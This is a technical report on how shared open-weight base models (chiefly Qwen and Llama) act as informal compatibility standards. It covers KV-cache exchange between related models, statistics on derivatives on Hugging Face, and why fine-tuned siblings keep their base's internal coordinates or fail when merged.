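# Shared open-weight base models as de facto standards for internal compatibility between AI developers

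## Model lineages, internal states and what it means for two models to be compatible

An open-weight base model is a language model that a developer has trained on a large body of text and whose weights anyone can download. Many other developers take one of a few popular bases, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, train it further and release the result under their own names. Models that start from the same weights still share much of their internal representation, and numbers computed by one can sometimes be used in another, although nobody designed the models for this. A popular base may therefore work as a de facto standard between developers, meaning a convention that prevails because enough people have adopted it, whether or not a standards body drafted or approved it.

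A model's name doesn't reliably show which other models it shares weights with. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and a much smaller model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. R1 has 671 billion weights, also called parameters, and DeepSeek trained it from its own DeepSeek-V3-Base. The small model contains none of those weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) lists its base as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen team. DeepSeek trained that base for two or three passes over about 800,000 written examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning problems; an intermediate checkpoint of R1 answered each one several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. The other 200,000, on subjects such as writing, translation and factual questions, came from the pipeline for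 an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek trained five other models on the same examples, three of them built on Qwen2.5 and two on Llama. All six carry DeepSeek's name and learned from the same text, but their weights come from different base models. In the licence notes on its model card, DeepSeek also goes by base model, tracing the Qwen-based models to Qwen's Apache 2.0 licence and the Llama-based ones to Meta's licences.

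The nearest relatives of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B include Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own chat version of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and OpenR1-Distill-7B. According to the model card for Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, its makers also started from a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained it on text from R1, using 350,000 checked reasoning traces. These models are siblings, meaning that they derive from the same base checkpoint. All the models that descend from that checkpoint form a lineage.

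### Weights, hidden states and the key-value cache

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They are stored in large matrices and stay fixed while the model runs. Software first splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a model with seven or eight billion weights, and each layer adds another vector to it. The result after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that a hidden state has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

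Information moves between tokens through attention. In each layer, the model multiplies a token's hidden state *h* by three learned matrices to get a query *q* = *W*<sub>Q</sub>*h*, a key *k* = *W*<sub>K</sub>*h* and a value *v* = *W*<sub>V</sub>*h*. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far by taking their dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. A high score gives that token a large weight, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Real models run many such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache. The step that fills this cache from a prompt is called prefill.

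Ordinarily a cache only saves a model from reading the same text twice. Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025), in *KVComm*, used it to pass information between two models:

1. The sender reads a document in a single pass and stores keys and values at every layer.
2. It transmits the keys and values of selected layers. The document itself stays behind.
3. The receiver, which has only a question, places the sender's keys and values in front of its own at the same layers. In symbols, *k*<sub>r</sub> becomes [*k*<sub>s</sub>; *k*<sub>r</sub>] and *v*<sub>r</sub> becomes [*v*<sub>s</sub>; *v*<sub>r</sub>].
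4. The receiver answers. Its queries now score against the sender's keys as well as its own, much as if it had read the document.

If the sender used text instead of a cache, it would have to write a message token by token without knowing the question, and the receiver would have to read that message from the beginning. Shi, Chiesa and colleagues tested only pairs made up of two copies of one model or two fine-tuned versions of one base. Several pairs combined models from unconnected developers. In one, the sender was an "uncensored" Qwen2.5-7B by the Hugging Face user Orion-zhen, and the receiver was Bespoke-Stratos-7B, from the company Bespoke Labs.

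The restriction was there because in step 4 the queries come from the receiver's weights and the keys from the sender's, so a dot product between them is meaningful only if both models use the same coordinates. Suppose keys have just two numbers, and the receiver uses the first to mark dates. Its query for a date, (2, 0), then scores 6 against a date's key, (3, 0). If the sender used the second number for dates, it would store the same date as (0, 3), the score would be 0, and the receiver would miss it. The sender would still work correctly by itself, because its own queries also use the second number. Training from random starting weights settles such choices arbitrarily, whereas fine-tuning mostly keeps the choices already in the starting model.

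### Derivatives and distillation

Hugging Face, the largest platform for open-weight models, distinguishes four ways of making a derivative model in its *Model Cards* documentation. Full fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model and may change every weight. An adapter leaves the existing weights unchanged and adds a small trained component. The best-known kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices *B* and *A* to a weight matrix *W*, so the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, for instance 4 bits each instead of 16. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them.

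Uploaders can declare a model's parent in a field called "base_model". The name can mislead, since the declared parent is often a derivative itself. For example, DeepSeek built its 70-billion-parameter distilled model on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned for chat. There is a related ambiguity about who gets credit for a download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which traces downloads on the platform, regards it as valid to credit a derivative's downloads to either its own maker or the developer of the base.

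Distillation through text differs from all four because only text passes between the models. One model, the teacher, writes answers, and a developer trains another model, the student, on them. The two can therefore differ in size, architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and the developer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights. The student learns some of the teacher's behaviour, but its internal coordinates come from the checkpoint the developer started with, which for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The distilled model may reason in the style of its teacher, R1, but the resemblance is no reason to think that either could use the other's cache.

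### A ladder of relatedness

Pairs of models fall into five degrees of relatedness, from the closest to the most distant.

| Relation | Example | Common ancestor for the weights | Cache dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint | Two running copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The weights are identical | Identical |
| Siblings | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and OpenR1-Distill-7B | Yes | Normally match |
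| Same family, another size | Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B | Normally none | Usually differ |
| Same family, later generation | Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B | Normally none | Vary from case to case |
| Unrelated | Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B | None | Usually differ |

Two copies of the same checkpoint can exchange a cache without loss if the text before the cached passage is the same. Commercial services rely on this when they reuse the cache of a long system prompt for many requests.

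Siblings can vary widely in how closely their hidden states match those of their base and each other. Tsatsos compared the hidden states of base models and their derivatives on the same prompts, using the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means the same direction. The cosine was at least 0.9998 for derivatives trained by reinforcement learning alone, and ranged from 0.79 to 0.96 for DeepSeek's distilled models. Siblings here also include a base and its own derivative, and two LoRA adapters on one base. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* studies the last case, in which one adapter uses another's cache without conversion.

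A family name such as Qwen2.5 covers checkpoints of several sizes, which the developer normally trained separately, each from its own random start. According to *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026), models of different sizes keep their keys and values in different spaces, so a cache needs a fitted map, or translator, to move between them. *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (2026) reports that researchers have also trained translators between models with different architectures.

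A later generation, as the table uses the term, begins only when the developer pretrains a new base, and version numbers do not reliably show when that happens. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a sibling of GLM-5.2 despite its higher number. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026) notes that Z.ai built it on GLM-5.2's base model and credits its gains to post-training, the training that follows the main pretraining run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 is likewise a further-trained version of the V4-Flash preview from April 2026.

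### Matching shapes, shared ancestry and demonstrated compatibility

The ladder orders models by descent, which is only one of three things people mean when they call two models compatible.

Matching tensor shapes are the easiest to check. A tensor is a block of numbers, and a KV cache is a set of tensors whose dimensions depend on the number of layers, the number of key-value heads in each layer and the length of each head's vectors. Anyone can read these from a model's configuration file. If the shapes differ, the receiver has no defined way to take in the cache, which is why Shi, Chiesa and colleagues left exchange between families aside. If they match, the software runs without an error message, but this is little evidence that the receiver can use the cache. According to *HARD-KV* (2026), Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have the same number of layers, heads and key-value heads, and heads of the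 same size, although one model has twice as many weights. A program would therefore accept the smaller model's cache in the larger one, whether or not the larger model could use the contents. According to *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026), models that share an architecture and tokenizer but have different weights are guaranteed to have matching tensor shapes, but not matching KV values.

Models with shared ancestry are likely to have common coordinates, but their shapes may differ, since some merges stack layers from two siblings and end up deeper than either. Siblings may also encode position differently. Qwen models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text. OpenR1-Distill-7B is one example. Its developers raised the base frequency, which determines these angles, to 300,000 so that they could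 train on longer texts. Its keys could therefore be misaligned with those of a sibling that kept the old setting, even if fine-tuning had barely changed the weights.

Latent compatibility is the degree to which a receiver can use a sender's internal states without a translator, and only a test can establish it. Shi, Zheng and Lou score such tests against two reference points. The floor is the receiver's score when it answers with no documents, and the ceiling is its score when it reads the documents itself. The measure is the share of the gap that the borrowed cache recovers:

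(score with the borrowed cache − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A result of 1 means the cache worked as well as the text. The result can also fall below 0, which means the receiver would have done better with neither. A cache depends on the text that came before the cached passage as well as on the model's weights. If one agent caches a document under one system prompt and another agent uses that cache under a different one, the answers can get worse even when both agents run the same checkpoint. Shi, Zheng and Lou therefore vary the weights and the preceding text separately.

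Tests of this kind give widely different results, even when the two models in a pair have the same core architecture and size. Tao and colleagues gave new releases of such models the unmodified caches of their predecessors and asked them to look up single entries in long lists of records. With lists of about 32,000 tokens, GLM-5.3 found 86.5% of the entries from its own cache and 90.6% from GLM-5.2's. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 found 55.2% from its own cache but only 13.0% from that of the earlier Qwen3-30B-A3B, even after the researchers corrected for a difference in position encoding.

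A good score doesn't show that the receiver behaves as it would have with its own cache. On the same task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 answered 60 of 192 questions correctly with its predecessor's cache, compared with 49 with its own. It gained 24 correct answers but lost 13 of the original 49. That is an improvement for an agent that needs a fact from a document. But an operator who had tested the receiver on its own caches and expected the same answers afterwards would find that more than a quarter of the correct ones were now wrong.

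## How a few base families came to underlie most open-weight derivatives

Models that share a base are the most likely to be able to use each other's internal states, so the reach of any informal standard depends on how often developers choose the same base. Since 2023, the usual choice for language models has moved from Mistral to Llama and then to Qwen. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked this change across about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face's model platform, the Hub, and measured what share of each month's new derivatives was built on each company's base models.

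In December 2023, 57% of new derivatives were built on models from the French company Mistral, chiefly Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. Alibaba's Qwen models had a 1% share in January 2024. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, and Meta's share peaked at 44% in August. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and from then on Qwen took developers from both Mistral and Meta. By February 2026, Qwen had 69% of new derivatives and Meta had 11%.

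Lambert and Brand date Qwen's lead to June 2024, but they attribute that month's jump mostly to spam, so September is the safer starting point. The 69% figure also needs care because it covers only the month in which Alibaba released Qwen3.5. From May 2025 to March 2026, Lambert and Brand describe the shares as fairly stable, with Qwen at 40% or more and growing slowly, and Llama and Google's Gemma at about 10% each.

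Qwen's cumulative downloads passed Llama's only in September 2025, a year after Qwen2.5 came out. By March 2026, Qwen had about twice as many, with 942 million against Llama's 476 million.

Some companies' open models are heavily used but rarely modified. Chinese developers' models were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, and all but about one percentage point of that share belonged to Alibaba. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models hosted by many companies, DeepSeek had 31% of open-model traffic in January 2026 and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27%. Both companies reached those shares with very large models that few outsiders can afford to train further.

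### What the counts include

Lambert and Brand identify a derivative by its "base_model" tag, which is sometimes wrong. They count a derivative only if the named parent is on their list of tracked models and the derivative has more than five lifetime downloads. They also leave out conversions to GGUF and MLX, two formats for running a model on a personal computer. Their list has no image generators or embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search.

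These filters suit a study of what developers choose to build on, since converting a model's format involves no training. They are less suited to studying compatibility, because they exclude quantized copies, which are some of the models closest to the base. Even without the filters, the count would miss models that were never uploaded, such as a version of Qwen that a company fine-tunes for its own use, and models that exist only on other platforms, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Each derivative also counts once, however many times it was downloaded.

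Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), published on 14 August, reported 151,448 Qwen derivatives on the Hub. According to Constellation Research, which quotes the passage, that was 2.6 times the figure for all of Meta's models and 4.7 times the figure for Llama alone. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. Between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives were added each day through the first seven months of 2026, so the growth did not come only in bursts after each launch.

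Alibaba gives a number about twice as high. In an emailed statement reported in Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026), the company put Qwen's derivatives at more than 300,000 without explaining its method. Part of the difference is probably that Alibaba's figure includes derivatives on platforms other than Hugging Face. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a reprint of a China Daily article, compares the 300,000 with 151,448 "on Hugging Face alone".

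The definition of a derivative probably matters more. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but more than 200,000 models when it included every model tagged Qwen. If the same ratio held in August, the looser definition would have given about 270,000 on the Hub, and models on ModelScope could make up the rest. This is a guess at Alibaba's method, but the numbers it requires are plausible.

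Most of these derivatives are adapters. When the Hub's total for Qwen stood at 134,553, earlier in 2026, it consisted of:

| Kind of derivative | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 94,320 | 70% |
| Fine-tunes | 28,908 | 21% |
| Quantized copies | 9,564 | 7% |
| Other | 1,761 | 1% |

Qwen leads because of its adapters. Google's models had more fine-tunes (32,433), and Meta's Llama accounts had 21,056. A high share of adapters helps compatibility because adapters leave the base model's weights unchanged. But adapters are also quick to produce in bulk, so a large number of them doesn't necessarily mean many serious projects.

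Some of these derivatives have nothing to do with language agents. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, had 38,823 derivatives from only 17 base models, and 97% of them were adapters, which people commonly train to reproduce a particular style or subject. Alibaba also publishes image generators under the Qwen name. The Hub's totals are grouped by organisation and don't separate image models from language models, so an unknown number of the 94,320 adapters are for image models. The shares in *The ATOM Report* don't have this problem.

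The breakdown certainly undercounts quantized copies. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the summer report, gives 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, three times the number in the breakdown. Growth over a few months cannot explain the difference. Uploaders may have labelled many conversions as something else, or named an intermediate model as the parent.

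凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey, gives the most recent total, more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives at the end of November. That implies at least 170 new ones a day since August, close to the earlier rate. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the platform, but likes are a poor guide to how much a model is used. In the summer report, only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded.

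It is too early to know whether developers will take up Qwen4 in the same way. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba launched the flagship on 16 November and, unlike with earlier flagships, did not release the weights, so nobody outside the company can build on it. On 4 December Alibaba released the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as designed for local deployment. The Chinese news notice 钛媒体's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* reports that the model has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify it and use it commercially.

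### The shape of the family trees

The 134,553 Qwen derivatives listed 271 Qwen models as parents, an average of about 500 derivatives per parent. That average is probably far from typical, because activity on the Hub is very uneven. By August 2026, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

The trees also have several levels. Alibaba might release a base and a chat version, a volunteer might repackage the chat version for easier training, someone else might train an adapter on that copy, and another person might convert the result for use on a laptop. Outsiders do nearly all the work at the lower levels. Of the 28,531 GGUF conversions, Qwen's team published 54. The summer report ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-train copies, as the third-largest source of derivatives after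 Qwen and Google, and many of its copies are of Qwen models. A model with Unsloth as its declared parent may therefore descend from a Qwen model without being counted in Qwen's total.

Developers without a company or university behind them increased their share of downloads from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to Hugging Face's spring report, which draws on the download study by Longpre and colleagues. Many of them quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's base models, so they influence which model families reach ordinary users.

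An early base model could stay widely used after better ones appear simply because it came first, much as a founder effect in biology keeps the traits of a population's first few members common. Individual checkpoints do last. Thirteen of the Hub's 25 most downloaded models date from 2022 and none from 2026. Among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the most downloaded in May 2026 was still Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from July 2024, with 152 million downloads, ahead of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 134 million. Cumulative totals favour older models, and automated software tests repeatedly download the same small models. But these effects can't explain why Llama kept a steady 10% of *new* derivatives through a period in which Meta released few models.

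A brand's lead has been much less durable. Mistral fell from more than half of all new derivatives to second place or lower in under a year, and by February 2026 all European developers together had 4%. Interest in a typical model also fades quickly. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, by Choksi and colleagues, which the spring report cites, puts the average period of engagement at about six weeks. An early start seems to keep people using a checkpoint they have already built on, but not to ensure that new projects use the same developer's models.

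### Why developers choose the same base

Model size is probably the main reason a few base families underlie most derivatives. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, and most developers have little hardware. Models under 10 billion parameters made up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Qwen had 44% of the downloads in that range. DeepSeek had 47% of the downloads above 250 billion parameters, but only 7,439 derivatives compared with Qwen's 134,553. Even DeepSeek built its small distilled models on Qwen and Llama, because it had no models of its own at that size. Several of Alibaba's Chinese rivals, including Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters.

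Alibaba had released more than 460 open models under the Qwen name by August 2026. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, Alibaba updated the family often and extended it to new sizes, tasks and kinds of data, so developers reused it as a component in many settings and its influence did not depend on any single version. A team that has learned to fine-tune one Qwen model can move to a larger or a specialised one without changing much of its software.

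Licences also matter, though perhaps less than people say. The summer report names Apache 2.0 as one reason for Qwen's lead, along with its regular releases and range of sizes. Permissive terms are now common among Chinese developers. Of 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters that Hugging Face tracked, 59% used Apache 2.0 and 22% used the similarly permissive MIT licence. But Mistral 7B also had an Apache licence, and it lost its lead to Llama, which Meta released under its own, more restrictive terms. Developers may expect a default base to have a permissive licence, but such a licence may not be enough to make a model the default. Meta later used Apache 2.0 itself, for Muse-Glimmer-30B in autumn 2026.

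Tools also draw developers to popular bases. When many people use a base, others publish ready-to-train copies, conversions and instructions for it, which saves the next developer time. Rai describes the resulting cycle, in which adoption leads to more derivatives and these bring in new users. Developers can contribute to this cycle without considering hidden states or caches. Economists would call it a network effect, which is how many de facto standards became established.

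Large models also share bases, but Qwen does not dominate among them. Most American open releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 built on Chinese models, according to The AI Wire's summary of the summer report.

### From a brand's share to the chance of a common base

It would be easy to conclude from a share of 69% that most pairs of new derivatives are siblings. Suppose someone picks two derivatives at random. If a fraction *p*<sub>1</sub> of all derivatives descends from base 1, a fraction *p*<sub>2</sub> from base 2 and so on, both picks come from base 1 with probability *p*<sub>1</sub>², and the chance that they share any base is the sum of the squares:

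*P* = *p*<sub>1</sub>² + *p*<sub>2</sub>² + *p*<sub>3</sub>² + …

The chance that two randomly chosen derivatives have the same base is the sum of the bases' squared shares, which economists call the Herfindahl index and use to measure market concentration. If all of Qwen were one base, its 69% share in February 2026 would contribute 0.69², or about 0.48, and Meta's 11% would add only 0.01. Even on this generous assumption, the chance is slightly below one half.

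Qwen's sizes and generations normally come from separate pretraining runs, however, so Qwen is several bases rather than one. If a share *s* is divided evenly among *n* separately pretrained checkpoints, its contribution falls from *s*² to *s*²/*n*. With ten checkpoints, an illustrative number, Qwen's contribution would fall from 0.48 to about 0.05.

Download counts allow a rough check on that number. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of May 2026, and 27 of the 70 are Qwen models. Some of these are chat, coding or vision versions of the same text model. Assuming each descends from the text model of its own generation that is closest in size, they form 17 lineages. The largest, around Qwen3-1.7B, has 19% of the downloads. Two random picks weighted by downloads fall into the same lineage about 11% of the time, close to the 10% expected from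 ten equally popular lineages.

| Assumption about Qwen's derivatives | Contribution at a 69% share | Contribution at a 40% share |
|---|---|---|
| All from one base | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Split evenly over ten bases (illustrative) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Split over 17 lineages in proportion to downloads | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Downloads are only a proxy for derivatives, and people may fine-tune some checkpoints far more often than their downloads suggest. Still, the true chance that two random Qwen derivatives share a base would have to be several times higher than estimated to exceed 50%. The 40% column is the better guide to models released over a longer period. New generations lower the chance further for a time. If developers now move to Qwen4, Qwen's share may hold steady or rise while its derivatives are split between the new checkpoints and the old ones still in use.

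Two agents that work together are more likely to share a base than two picked at random, because developers with similar hardware and similar tasks will probably choose models of about the same size. For the ten most downloaded models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from all companies, the same calculation gives a roughly 0.2 chance of a common base, mainly because so many downloads go to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

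## Why fine-tuned models keep the internal coordinates of their base

The neurons in a network layer have no natural order. A developer could swap two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, and the network would still give the same output for every input. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with their internal values in different positions.

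A network with two hidden neurons can show the effect. Suppose its first input is 1 if a text contains a date and its second is 1 if the text contains a name. The network multiplies the inputs by a weight matrix to get two hidden numbers, multiplies those by two output weights and adds the results. The table compares this network with a copy whose neurons are reordered and with a fine-tuned copy.

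| Network | Hidden numbers for a date | Output weights | Output for a date | Output from the original's (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | 6 | 6 |
| Reordered twin | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | 6 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned copy | (3.1, 0.1) | (2, 1) | 6.3 | 6 |

Nobody could tell the twin from the original by their outputs, but the twin interprets the message (3, 0) as the original would interpret (0, 3), as a strong sign of a name. The fine-tuned copy computes slightly different numbers from the original but still interprets the original's message almost correctly.

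A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits, so two training runs from different random starts are extremely unlikely to settle on the same one. Transformers are a little more constrained because every layer adds to the same hidden state, so any reordering of that state must be the same throughout the model. Attention heads allow more freedom. A developer could multiply all the values in a head by any invertible matrix and undo this in the matrix applied to the head's output. The same method works for keys and queries, though rotary position embedding limits the choice of matrix.

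Training on the same data doesn't remove the problem. In *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026) trained three 100-million-parameter models on the same mix of English, Spanish and Russian text, each from a different random seed. They did not expect the caches to be interchangeable, so they connected them through trained translators, each typically about a quarter the size of its model.

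Fine-tuning starts from the base model's arrangement of internal coordinates, and nothing in the process pushes the model towards another. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the model's error. A twin of the model with its coordinates reordered makes exactly the same errors, so switching to it would not reduce the error, and the networks in between generally perform worse than either.

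*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports direct evidence that training depends on the starting coordinates. The researchers examined five models that other developers had trained from the same checkpoint by reinforcement learning, using different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of weights that any two runs had changed overlapped by 55% to 60%, depending on the matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The excess overlap disappeared when the researchers rotated a model's weights in a way that left its outputs unchanged, so which weights training changes depends on more than what the model computes.

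### How a small change in the weights spreads through the layers

Let *w*<sub>l</sub> be the base's weights in layer *l*, and *w*<sub>l</sub> + *δ*<sub>l</sub> those of a derivative. Let *h*<sub>l</sub> be the base's hidden states as they enter that layer, for all tokens together, and *h*′<sub>l</sub> the derivative's. Each layer computes a function *f*<sub>l</sub> and adds the result to what came in:

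*h*<sub>l+1</sub> = *h*<sub>l</sub> + *f*<sub>l</sub>(*h*<sub>l</sub>, *w*<sub>l</sub>)

*h*′<sub>l+1</sub> = *h*′<sub>l</sub> + *f*<sub>l</sub>(*h*′<sub>l</sub>, *w*<sub>l</sub> + *δ*<sub>l</sub>)

Write *e*<sub>l</sub> = *h*′<sub>l</sub> − *h*<sub>l</sub> for the difference between the two models. If *e*<sub>l</sub> and *δ*<sub>l</sub> are both small, the slopes of *f*<sub>l</sub> are enough to estimate the next difference:

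*e*<sub>l+1</sub> ≈ (*I* + *J*<sub>l</sub>)*e*<sub>l</sub> + *G*<sub>l</sub>*δ*<sub>l</sub>

Here *J*<sub>l</sub> is the slope with respect to the hidden states, *G*<sub>l</sub> is the slope with respect to the weights, and *I* is the identity matrix. The term with *e*<sub>l</sub> passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the term with *δ*<sub>l</sub> adds what this layer's own changed weights contribute. If fine-tuning left the input vectors alone, then *e*<sub>0</sub> = 0, and after *L* layers the difference is a sum with one term per layer:

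*e*<sub>L</sub> ≈ Σ<sub>l</sub> (*I* + *J*<sub>L−1</sub>) … (*I* + *J*<sub>l+1</sub>) *G*<sub>l</sub>*δ*<sub>l</sub>

To first order, halving every weight change halves the difference in the hidden states. The same reasoning applies to a key-value cache. Ignoring the normalisation before each attention step, a derivative's key differs from the base's by about *W*<sub>K</sub>*e*<sub>l</sub> + Δ*W*<sub>K</sub>*h*<sub>l</sub>, where *h*<sub>l</sub> is the base's hidden state at layer *l*, *e*<sub>l</sub> is the difference between the derivative's hidden state and the base's, and Δ*W*<sub>K</sub> is the change in the key matrix. Both terms are small if the weight changes are small.

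The total difference between the hidden states of a fine-tuned model and its base depends heavily on how later layers change the differences they receive. Suppose each of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 28 layers adds a difference equal to 0.1% of the hidden state's length. If these differences all point the same way and later layers leave them unchanged, they add up to 2.8%. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel and come to about 0.5%. If they all point the same way and each layer also enlarges the incoming difference by 10%, the total is about 13%.

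The estimate leaves out products of small quantities, so it fails once the weight changes are large. It can also fail when a small difference pushes the model past a threshold. For example, attention may switch from one token to another, or a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its subnetworks for each token, may use a different one. The derivation also assumes that both models process the same text. Once they generate different words, their hidden states diverge even if their coordinates match.

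In measurements on real models, fine-tuning shifts hidden states far more in the last layers than in earlier ones. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares base models with versions trained on written examples. In a 40-layer model, the average shift stayed below 1.0 through about the first 35 layers, then climbed to more than 12 in the last five. Some of this increase may occur because hidden-state vectors normally grow longer with depth, but the late layers also have the most influence on the next word, which the examples train the model to predict.

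How far a model drifts from its base also depends on the task. *SliceFine* (2025) measures this drift with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores whether inputs with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other. Models fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases stayed close to their base even when larger updates were allowed. Those fine-tuned to judge sentiment or grammar drifted in the upper layers, and larger updates increased the drift. The first-order estimate is therefore probably safer for paraphrase models.

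### Averaging the weights of siblings

If two models use the same arrangement, averaging their weights should give a working model. In the two-neuron example, the average of the original and the fine-tuned copy outputs 6.15 for a date, halfway between their outputs. Averaging the original with its reordered copy makes the two neurons identical. The resulting model outputs 4.5 for a date and 3 for a name, while the two models that were averaged both output 6 and 2.

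Researchers call two models linearly mode-connected if every model on the straight line between them, (1 − *t*)*θ*<sub>A</sub> + *tθ*<sub>B</sub> for *t* from 0 to 1, performs about as well as the two ends. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, cite Frankle and colleagues' 2020 work for this property and describe it as widely observed between fine-tuned variants of one model. In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues, and separately Matena and Raffel, combined fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. Ilharco and colleagues followed in 2023 with the task vector, *τ* = *θ*<sub>fine-tuned</sub> − *θ*<sub>base</sub>, which isolates what fine-tuning changed. To merge *K* siblings, a developer adds a scaled average of their task vectors to the base:

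*θ*<sub>merged</sub> = *θ*<sub>base</sub> + *c*(*τ*<sub>1</sub> + … + *τ*<sub>K</sub>)/*K*

Merging is now routine, and the Canadian company Cohere has used it in training its commercial models. The success of merging is good evidence that models fine-tuned from the same base occupy one region of weight space, since averaging combines weights position by position and would scramble models whose weights were arranged differently. A failed merge is weaker evidence that they don't, because the merged model has not itself been trained and can perform badly even when its parents' hidden states are compatible.

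Merges fail often enough to matter. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 merges in four model families, of which fifteen were harmless and seven scored far below the base model. One of the failed merges combined Alibaba's mathematics and coding specialists, both built from Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the specialists scored 84.4% and 81.8% separately, but a plain merge of the two scored only 22.0%. On a programming test, the merged model scored 13.4%, lower than even the mathematics specialist's 34.1%.

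Lee and colleagues predict such failures from the variance of the task vectors. If one specialist raises a weight by 0.02 and the other lowers it by 0.02, the average change is zero and the variance is 0.0004. If both raise it by 0.02, the variance is zero. The warning score is *c*√(*V*/*K*), where *V* is the variance averaged over the weights. It estimates how much noise the merge adds to the base. A threshold on this score flagged five of the seven failures and no harmless merges. They then predicted the outcomes of 14 further merges in advance and got 12 right.

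They also tracked how two copies of the same base approached the threshold as one trained on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. At a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, the score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of text, so quadrupling the text about doubled the score. A higher learning rate made both models better in their own fields but pushed the pair over the threshold, and merging them failed, as predicted.

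Cao and colleagues merged more siblings, eight at a time. In about two thirds of their 25 groups of LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B, the worst-hit task lost more than 30% of its score. They also averaged eight versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained on a different language test. Accuracy on sentiment fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%, but on a two-way test of what pronouns refer to, it fell from 78.9% to 19.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the merging method made little difference. Differences between the siblings' hidden states predicted the failures well, while four measures of conflict between their weights hardly predicted them.

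The apparent contradiction with Lee and colleagues, whose score uses only weights, may arise because their score depends on the absolute size of the changes. All four of Cao and colleagues' measures are relative, such as the share of weights that two siblings moved in opposite directions, so they give the same result whether the changes are small or large. Lee and colleagues also found that disagreement about direction was a poor guide. The first-order estimate is another reason to think size matters, since it holds only while the changes are small.

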